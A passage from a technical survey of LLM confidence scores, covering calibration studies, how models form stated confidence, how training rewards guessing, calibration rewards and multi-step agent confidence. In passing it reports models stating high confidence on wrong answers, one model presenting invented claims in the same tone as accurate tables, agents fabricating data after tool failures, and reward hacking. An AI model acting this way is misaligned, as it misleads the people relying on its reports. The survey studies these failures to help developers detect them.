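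Switching reasoning off does not always solve this. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports that with reasoning off, both models returned token probabilities, but returned an empty list when the output had to follow a fixed format, which extraction pipelines usually need. These reports concern particular versions, so developers should test the exact model and settings before designing a system around token probabilities.

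| Score | What it needs | What it can detect | What it often misses | Available for closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the generated tokens | Answers the model found unlikely | False values that are easy to predict | Only if the provider returns them |
| Agreement and semantic entropy | Several answers, and a way to compare their meaning | Errors that vary between samples | Repeated errors and shared bad input | Yes, in the discrete version |
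| Stated confidence | A request in the prompt | Errors for which the model states a low percentage | Errors for which it states a high one | Yes |
| Judge | A second model, preferably with the source | Conflicts with the material it receives | Plausible errors it has no evidence against | Yes |
| Composite | Several other signals | Whatever its parts detect, if the average does not hide it | Errors that none of its parts check for | Depends on the parts |
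| Whole-run features | Token probabilities from every step, and labelled runs | Patterns that came before past failures | New kinds of failure | Only if the provider returns token probabilities |
| Internal probe | Internal states and labelled runs | Signs of failure that the text may not show | Failures unlike those in its training data | Generally no |

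## What a model's stated percentage measures

Stated confidence costs almost nothing to collect and works with closed models, so many systems use it as their default score. The 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested were 9 points too confident on average, but that average combines errors in both directions. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got only 58.6% right, and mostly underconfident on easier science questions.

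The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary the difficulty without changing the subject. It gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model estimates the age at death and the chance that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US actuarial tables supply the real chance. With a margin of 1 year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the real chance was 92.0%. Stated confidence therefore rose by only 46 percentage points between the two margins, while the real chance rose by 82.

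People show the same pattern, known as the hard-easy effect. If confidence changes too little with difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A model that looks well calibrated on a company's usual invoices may therefore be overconfident on blurred or unusual ones.

The five reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the other six. They stated 53.5% on average against a real chance of 54.2%, while the others stated 66.5% against 52.8%. But LifeEval gives the model the width of the margin, and the actuarial tables are public, so a model that reasons can estimate the chance. An agent reading a company filing has no such information about how likely it is to misread a figure. The other six models also rounded 91.4% of their percentages to a multiple of five, so thresholds of 0.93 and 0.95 would usually accept the same records from them.

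### Clustering near the top of the scale

Newer models differ greatly in how they use the scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six of them on work resembling a business pipeline. Each model answered 41 questions three times from a folder of synthetic financial documents and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the clean condition, and many irrelevant ones as well in the buried condition.

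With clean folders, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence score between 90 and 100. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same range, where its average confidence was 94.5% and 94.8% of its answers were right. The table shows the buried condition and leaves out answers that had no confidence score.

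| Model | Answers scored 90 to 100 | Average confidence in that range | Right in that range | Right below 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 98.4% | 81.4% | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 23 of 37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 93.1% | 91.8% | 21 of 37 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62% | 94.0% | 93.4% | 20 of 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1 of 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82% | 97.4% | 78.2% | 12 of 22 |

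The most accurate model does not necessarily give the most useful scores. GPT-5.6 Sol got more answers right than Qwen3.8-Max (78.9% against 74.0%). But a program that accepted every answer scored 90 or higher and sent the rest to a reviewer would have accepted 22 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26 errors and only 5 of Qwen's 32. It would also have sent 20 correct Qwen answers to the reviewer.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely gave scores below 90, but 14 of the 16 answers they scored that low were wrong. The models also returned 14 answers without a score, and all 14 were wrong. A receiving program should therefore treat a missing score as a warning.

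These figures come from only 41 questions, two of them faulty, and depend on software that graded each answer by looking for the expected text. It rejected some correct answers, such as those that gave "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Under the original grading, 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more. A provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%, but confident errors remained common under every scoring Sánchez tried. Better grading would probably narrow GPT-5.6 Sol's 17-point gap, however. Fable 5's 4.6-point gap in the buried condition amounts to about four answers, so it may not be real.

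A single percentage can also cover both true and false claims. While preparing the paper, Sánchez received accurate tables from Fable 5 along with three invented claims about the study and its design. The model presented both in the same tone, and Sánchez found the invented claims only by checking the project's files.

Some other recent models rarely use the top of the scale. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents decades of satellite data and asked questions such as whether a lake had shrunk or a forest had burned. Each agent went through 226 questions three times and could decline to answer. It rated its confidence in a finished answer, which is easier to judge than the chance of succeeding at a long task before starting it. The table shows half of the agents.

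| Model | Answers at 0.9 or more | Right at 0.9 or more | Answers below 0.7 | Right below 0.7 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% | 37.4% | 79.0% | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8% | 100% | 44.3% | 77.6% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36.5% | 99.5% | 11.7% | 67.2% | 0.85 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41.3% | 96.4% | 11.2% | 72.0% | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.4% | 84.8% | 2.9% | 57.9% | 0.70 |
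| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.67 |

The perfect records of the two Claude models are based on few answers, about 13 for Opus 5.5 and 32 for Sonnet 5.5. The evidence that both were underconfident is stronger. Opus 5.5's confidence averaged about 0.70, but it was right in about 90% of the runs it answered.

A threshold of 0.9 would have sent 98% of Opus 5.5's answers to a reviewer but accepted 89% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers, of which about 15% were wrong. A developer who replaces one model with another therefore has to choose the threshold again, even if the prompt and the database field stay the same.

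Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence also changed least with difficulty. Some questions required the agent to map a change from the images, while others needed only a calculation from the data. Gemini 3 Flash was 25.7 points less accurate on the mapping questions, but its confidence was only 0.03 lower. GPT-6 Sol's confidence fell by 0.11, close to its 13.5-point drop in accuracy.

How a model uses the scale may depend on the task as well as the developer. Both Gemini models gave scores clustered near the top in their tests. But Anthropic's Fable 5 gave most of its answers 90 or more on the financial documents, while Opus 5.5 almost never scored its answers that high on the satellite data. The tasks, prompts and models all differed, so these two tests cannot separate their effects.

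In small models, stated confidence can be almost constant. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models stated 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers. Their stated confidence was only modestly able to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC between 0.527 and 0.683, and that ability came from the few answers with lower scores. Rescaling cannot separate correct from incorrect answers among the rest, because their scores are nearly the same.

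Cacioli also tried replacing the percentage with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The new prompt seems to have disrupted the models' answers, and five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right. Both prompts were short, and the models always chose the most probable next token, so a fuller prompt might produce more varied scores. Before measuring calibration, a developer can check for too little variation by counting how many different scores the model gives.

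### Commitment and correctness

Even when the scores vary, they may vary with something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's stated confidence mainly shows how ready it is to stand behind its answer. Each trial had three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A separate prompt asks how confident the model is in that answer, without mentioning any later decision.
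3. The model sees its answer again and decides whether to commit to it or abstain. A fictitious user receives the answer if the model commits, and "I don't know" if it abstains.

Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each kind of confidence score. One measured how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separated the answers the model committed to from those it withheld.

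The first four models, which included GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered without step-by-step reasoning. Their stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68 for correctness. Confidence ratings in verbal categories predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26, in all eight combinations of model and question set. With ratings from 0 to 100, the difference ranged from −0.05 to 0.25. Token probabilities predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and usually predicted the decision about equally well.

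Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, behaved similarly. Their stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median difference of 0.16. Token probabilities would not reliably have helped with these models, because stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two.

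The gap alone does not prove that stated confidence measures commitment. A model could state a rough estimate of its chance of being right and abstain whenever that estimate fell below some threshold. Its confidence would then predict its decisions better than its correctness, even though it was only an estimate of correctness. Similarly, if a weather forecaster takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, the forecasts will predict the umbrella perfectly but the rain imperfectly, even if they are honest and well calibrated.

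Kumaran tested this rival explanation by using token probabilities as a stand-in for the evidence behind the answer and removing the part of stated confidence that they could account for. If the explanation were right, Kumaran argues, only random noise would remain, and it would predict neither correctness nor the decision. But the remainder of the verbal ratings still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64), though not correctness (median 0.49). In the reverse calculation, the part of the token probabilities that stated confidence could not account for predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

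This shows that stated confidence contains a component related to the model's later behavior but not to the truth. It does not fully rule out the rival explanation, because the argument assumes that noise enters only when the model writes its rating. If the model's estimate of its chance of being right is inaccurate, and the same estimate guides its decision, this component would still predict the decision and not correctness. The rating would then be a poor estimate of correctness rather than a report of the model's readiness to commit, which is equally misleading for someone who receives the number.

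Kumaran also probed the internal state of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered and before it was told that it would have to commit or abstain. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns.

Kumaran then tested whether confidence affects the model's decision to answer or abstain by steering the model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its internal state while it runs. The pattern was the difference between the model's average internal states after high-confidence and low-confidence answers, minus the part connected with token probabilities. Pushing the model towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because it abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. Steering with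 the pattern connected with token probabilities also changed the decisions, so both kinds of confidence seem to influence them. The experiment covered one model and 200 questions, and it does not show that writing down a percentage causes the later decision.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let four models abstain from answering multiple-choice questions. The models' stated confidence helped predict when they would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities, but it predicted correctness less well than token probabilities did.

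Suppose the extracting agent in the Boeing example reports $71.2 billion with a confidence of 0.95. On the commitment account, the 0.95 mostly means that the agent would submit this figure even if it could withhold it. A developer might add the option to withhold figures as a second safeguard. But if the decision and the percentage come largely from the same internal state, their agreement provides little extra evidence that the figure is correct.

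### How a model forms the number

A model might assess its answer only when asked for a rating, or it might do so while answering and recall the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence for the second, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Gemma used more of the scale than Cacioli's small models did, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness.

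In one experiment, the researchers copied the model's internal state at the line break just after an answer in a trial where it had stated low confidence. They inserted that state at the same point in a trial where the model had stated high confidence. The rating in the second trial fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The model therefore seems to assess its answer before it sees any request for a rating, and to store that assessment at the line break.

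In another experiment, the researchers blocked information from passing directly from other parts of the text to the point where the model writes its rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an unimportant position. Blocking the line break instead changed about 21%, but only with a short prompt. With a longer prompt, the information may have reached the rating through the many words in between.

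Asking a model for a percentage therefore probably does not make it recheck its answer. A developer who wants a recheck has to ask for one separately.

The stored assessment also differs from token probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while its internal state after the answer explained considerably more. Cacioli likewise found that token probabilities barely predicted stated confidence in the small models, though their ratings varied so little that there was not much to predict.

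Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its confidence ratings too high. They studied two models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one before asking for a rating. In some cases, the model's rating was much lower for the correct answer than for its own wrong one. The researchers used these cases to trace the internal connections that had kept the rating high for the wrong answer.

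A small part of each model accounted for most of the effect. Keeping less than 0.6% of the connections active reproduced at least 70% of the effect, while removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The most important components were mostly the same across different sets of questions. They seem to produce high ratings by default, largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues suspect that post-training strengthens this tendency, but they did not test this.

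Steering these components away from high ratings reduced the calibration error on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. This supports the claim that the components help cause the overconfidence. But a low calibration error does not mean that a model's scores distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, as the nearly constant scores of other small Qwen models showed.

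The two accounts seem to conflict. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe stated confidence as the result of sophisticated self-evaluation, while Zhao and colleagues describe a mechanism that depends little on whether the answer is correct. The difference may come from what they studied. The first team examined why a fairly large model rates some answers higher than others, while the second examined why small models rate wrong answers highly, and selected cases where this was most obvious.

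Both accounts could be true of the same model if it first assessed its answer and other components then raised the rating as it wrote the number. No study has yet tested both steps in one model. Kumaran's probes in Gemma 4 suggest a compromise, because the internal state just after the answer contained some information about correctness, but much more about whether the model would commit.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to the leading closed models, whose internal states outside researchers cannot examine. In *EarthRecord*, the stated confidence of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85 for correctness, higher than any model reached in Kumaran's study. These models may assess their answers better, but the satellite questions also included distinct easy and hard types. A model can get a good AUROC on such a mixture by stating lower confidence on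 the hard type, even if its confidence does not separate right from wrong answers within that type. Kumaran's three steps need only text, so a developer could run them on a closed model with a few hundred questions from the intended task.

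## How training encourages guessing and shifts confidence

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give good answers, often through reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining makes some false answers unavoidable, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. Their paper is the journal version of the 2025 study behind OpenAI's explanation of hallucination.

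### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling or addition from examples because they follow rules, but no rule gives a stranger's birthday. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out how often a model should get such facts wrong after pretraining alone, even if the training text contains no errors. Applied to birthdays, the argument runs as follows:

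1. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text occur exactly once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of the birthday statements in further text from the same source would be new.
2. A model that imitates the source well therefore also produces a new birthday statement about 20% of the time.
3. Nothing in the training text tells the model which new statements are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right date.
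4. Almost all of the new statements are false, so the model hallucinates about 20% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues extend this result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between how often the model produces certain text and how often that text occurs in the training data. The paper calls this mismatch miscalibration, but it does not involve a confidence score attached to an answer. For birthdays with *s* = 0.20, *E* = 364 and a billion examples, the second and third terms are each about 0.005, so the error rate is at least 0.19 − δ. For country capitals, which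 occur many times in any large collection, *s* is close to zero and the formula gives no useful minimum error rate.

A more general result in the same paper links a pretrained model's errors in generating answers to its errors in recognizing valid ones. Suppose someone uses the model's probabilities to sort an even mix of valid and invalid answers. The model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice the share of the mix that this method sorts wrongly. If the probabilities don't distinguish valid answers from invalid ones at all, the method sorts half the mix wrongly, and nearly all the answers the model generates are invalid.

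This result also applies to models that represent a subject badly. Most published papers are mentioned in many places, so the formula for one-off facts doesn't explain why models so often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The $71.2 billion figure for Boeing needs a different explanation too, because the extracting agent could read the filing. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors that a program could catch by checking the answer against a source it already has.

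### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training removes many of these errors, but most tests give a model no credit for admitting ignorance. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. OpenAI reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

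A less reliable model can therefore score higher on accuracy. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule with a confidence threshold *t*, which the prompt states. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average:

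*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows what happens when a model has a 60% chance of being right.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

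(The 2025 version of the paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. Each cell below gives the average score on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without the method and then with it.

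| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Errors cost 1, rule not stated | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered all four models' scores when they were graded on accuracy, but raised them when the grading included a penalty of 1, whether or not the prompt stated the penalty. In this test, the penalty alone was enough to reverse the incentive. Stating it also helped, because the models could adjust. Grok 4, for example, scored 0.02 when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did.

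The models did not adjust enough when the penalty for errors increased. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### Objections and replies

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that penalizing wrong answers is not a new idea. Kalai and colleagues agree, and school exams have used such penalties for decades. They propose changing the main tests, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if models that guess still score best on all the others.

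A larger gap in the evidence is that the experiment compares scoring rules without training any models under them. Its figures also suggest that accuracy tests don't fully determine how models behave. They imply that when the prompt stated no rule, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions, compared with 1% to 7% for the other three models. Developers can evidently train a model to abstain even though abstaining lowers its accuracy score.

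Kalai and Vempala reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, though their paper's title may suggest it. OpenAI gives the counterexample of a system that answers using a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system never hallucinates. The minimum error rate does not apply to it because it does not imitate its training text.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not prevent this. But the setting assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for sums or for figures in a document the model can read.

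Search and other tools reduce the number of facts a model has to guess, but they don't change the scoring. If a search finds nothing, a test of accuracy still favors a guess over a report of failure. An agent has the same choice when a tool returns unusable data. This incentive might help explain why agents fabricate data after tool failures, though the experiments on those failures did not test how training had affected the models.

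Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely state a confidence threshold in ordinary questions. A pipeline developer could put one in every prompt, but it would work only as well as the model judges its own chance of being right. The negative scores at high penalties suggest these four models judged it poorly.

### What post-training does to calibration

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained GPT-4 model was also fairly well calibrated on such questions, but that its calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured the probability the model assigned to an option such as "B", not a percentage it wrote out.

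*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) concludes that post-training generally harms calibration, even when it improves accuracy. One cause it identifies is the chat format. Models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. But the paper also cites research in which such models' stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. Developers therefore cannot assume that post-training affects both scores in the same way.

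Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They expect standard training to keep harming calibration until developers measure it, but theirs is a position paper with no new experiments.

Among recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident about financial documents, while Claude Opus 5.5 was underconfident about satellite data. Outsiders would need scores from before and after post-training to tell how much it contributed to either result.

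### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating an accurate confidence. Suppose the model states a confidence *c*, and *Y* is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. One suitable reward is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², which subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score. If the answer's true chance of being correct is *p*, the average reward is:

*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

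Once the model has chosen its answer, only the last term depends on the confidence it states. That term is zero when *c* equals *p*, so the true probability earns the highest average reward. With *p* = 0.3:

- Stating 0.9 earns 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.19 = 0.43.
- Stating 0.3 earns 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79.

Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Some rules that look similar lack it. If the reward were 1 − |*c* − *Y*|, stating 0.3 would earn 0.58 on average, but stating 0 would earn 0.70, so training would push the model's confidence toward 0 or 1.

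A reward for calibration alone has a loophole. A model can give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state 0% confidence and collect the full reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses this reward:

*Y* − (*c* − *Y*)²

When the stated confidence is accurate, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns an average reward of *p*². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0. Not every proper scoring rule preserves this ranking. With a logarithmic penalty, the answer with a 30% chance would earn about −0.31, less than a deliberately wrong one.

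RLCR still rewards a guess (0.09) more than an answer that is certain to be wrong (0). But it also teaches the model to state a confidence of 0.3 with the guess, so a receiving program can reject it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The last two columns average the results on six other sets of questions that the model had not trained on.

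| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training for correctness alone, the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its calibration error of 0.37 equals its share of wrong answers, as we would expect if it stated about 100% confidence every time. This error was still lower than before training, because the model now got more questions right. On the other question sets, where accuracy barely changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

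RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. But its error of 0.21 on other questions is too high to take the percentages literally. Its advantage over a separate classifier also depends on the task. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, both approaches had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics problems, but the classifier ranked answers better (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67).

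Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a percentage reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

Rewarding a model directly for saying it is unsure can cause other problems. If abstaining always earns half a point, a model with a 40% chance of being right scores highest by never answering. *UCPO* (2026) links rewards for uncertainty to overconfidence and reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what its developers intended. It proposes adjusting the reward during training as the model improves and based on the question's difficulty.

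### Rewarding an agent for predicting the outcome

Scoring each step separately does not suit an agent, because a sensible action can belong to a run that later fails. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained an agent to state, at every step, its confidence that the whole task would succeed. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Training worked as follows:

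1. The agent attempts the same task six times and states a confidence with each action.
2. When an attempt ends, software labels all of its steps 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. Each step earns a reward based on 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², plus a small amount for stating the confidence in the right format. Successful attempts also earn a reward.
4. Reinforcement learning compares these rewards with the average for the task and makes the better responses more likely.

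Hathidara tested four versions of the calibration reward and a control that rewarded only the format. The calibration versions included a term to keep the confidence scores from collapsing to 0 or 1 or bunching together. This term makes the reward slightly inaccurate. In the basic version, when the true chance is 0.30, stating a confidence of about 0.36 gets the highest expected reward.

| Measure | Untrained | Format reward only | Four calibration rewards |
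|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Success among the most confident 10% of early steps | 49.3% | 46.5% | 56.1% to 65.7% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9% to 20.3% |

Much of the drop in calibration error, from 0.42 to below 0.12, came from the agent learning that success is rare. Successful attempts were shorter than failed ones, so they made up only about 5% of all steps. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated the average success rate would have a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores.

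The AUROC for the first three steps is better evidence that the agent learned something more, because a constant score would get 0.5. Most of the improvement in this AUROC came from telling tasks apart. When measured before the agent had received any feedback on its actions, AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, so the agent recognized earlier which tasks it was likely to fail.

Training did not make the agent detectably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which was the test Hathidara had chosen in advance. A developer could not rely on these scores to choose between two runs on the same filing. The scores also did not help to select whole tasks. Among the half of tasks with the highest average early confidence, the trained agent succeeded 35% to 36% of the time, compared with 36% for the untrained agent.

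Results elsewhere were mixed. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the trained agent got better at distinguishing between attempts at the same task in the first three steps, but comparison with the format-only control did not establish whether the calibration reward was responsible. In WebShop, a simulated online store, fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded, too few for a useful comparison. The main experiment also used only one training run for each version.

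Hathidara also trained agents on recorded runs from all three environments. A formula that used only the step number and output length often predicted these agents' success better than their own confidence did. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Step number and length alone | Trained confidence after removing their effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
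| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The last column shows that the trained confidence contained some information beyond step number and length. After the same adjustment, the untrained agents' confidence had an AUROC between 0.479 and 0.534, close to chance. The WebShop figures are the least certain because only about 20 of the recorded steps came from successful runs. Before training an agent this way, a developer should check whether a step counter already predicts success well enough.

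The form of the reward made little difference to the ranking. On the WebShop recordings, six forms gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882. One of them, the improper rule 1 − |*c* − *Y*|, gave 0.839, though it can still distort the confidence percentages.

Training also made another confidence score worse at predicting success. Before training, the average uncertainty in the agent's choice of tokens predicted success on ALFWorld with an AUROC of 0.741, higher than that of the trained agent's stated confidence. After training, its AUROC fell to 0.660 on ALFWorld and was below chance on the other two sets of recordings. A developer who trains an agent to state better percentages therefore has to retest any other confidence score the pipeline uses.

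## Why confidence breaks down over many steps and several agents

If an agent takes twenty steps, each with an independent 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A developer whose software records a confidence of 0.95 at every step might therefore multiply the scores to estimate the chance that the whole run succeeds. This estimate can be badly wrong even when every score is perfectly calibrated, because the steps of a run are rarely independent.

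### Why multiplying step scores fails

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to prove that step scores alone can't determine the chance that a whole run succeeds. An agent takes two steps, and the same toss of a fair coin decides both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is calibrated for each, and multiplying gives 1/4. If both steps succeed on heads, the true chance that the run succeeds is 1/2. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the chance is 0. The step scores are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only those scores must give the same answer for both.

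For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both succeed is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, which is 1 in the first coin example and −1 in the second. With more steps, the range of possible overall success rates widens. If twenty steps each succeed 95% of the time, they could all fail in the same 5% of runs, which leaves a 95% chance of success, or each could fail in a different 5%, so that every run contains a failure.

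In a pipeline, failures probably tend to occur together. A blurred scan of Boeing's filing could make an agent misread the costs for both years, while a clean one would let it read both correctly. When failures do occur together, multiplying the steps' separate success rates underestimates the chance that the whole run is correct. The product is exact if each rate is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. A developer can estimate those chances from past runs, but error-free runs become scarce at later steps.

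The confidence scores agents report are rarely probabilities of this kind, because an agent may not detect that an earlier step failed. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early mistake enters the history that the model reads at every later step and treats as fact.

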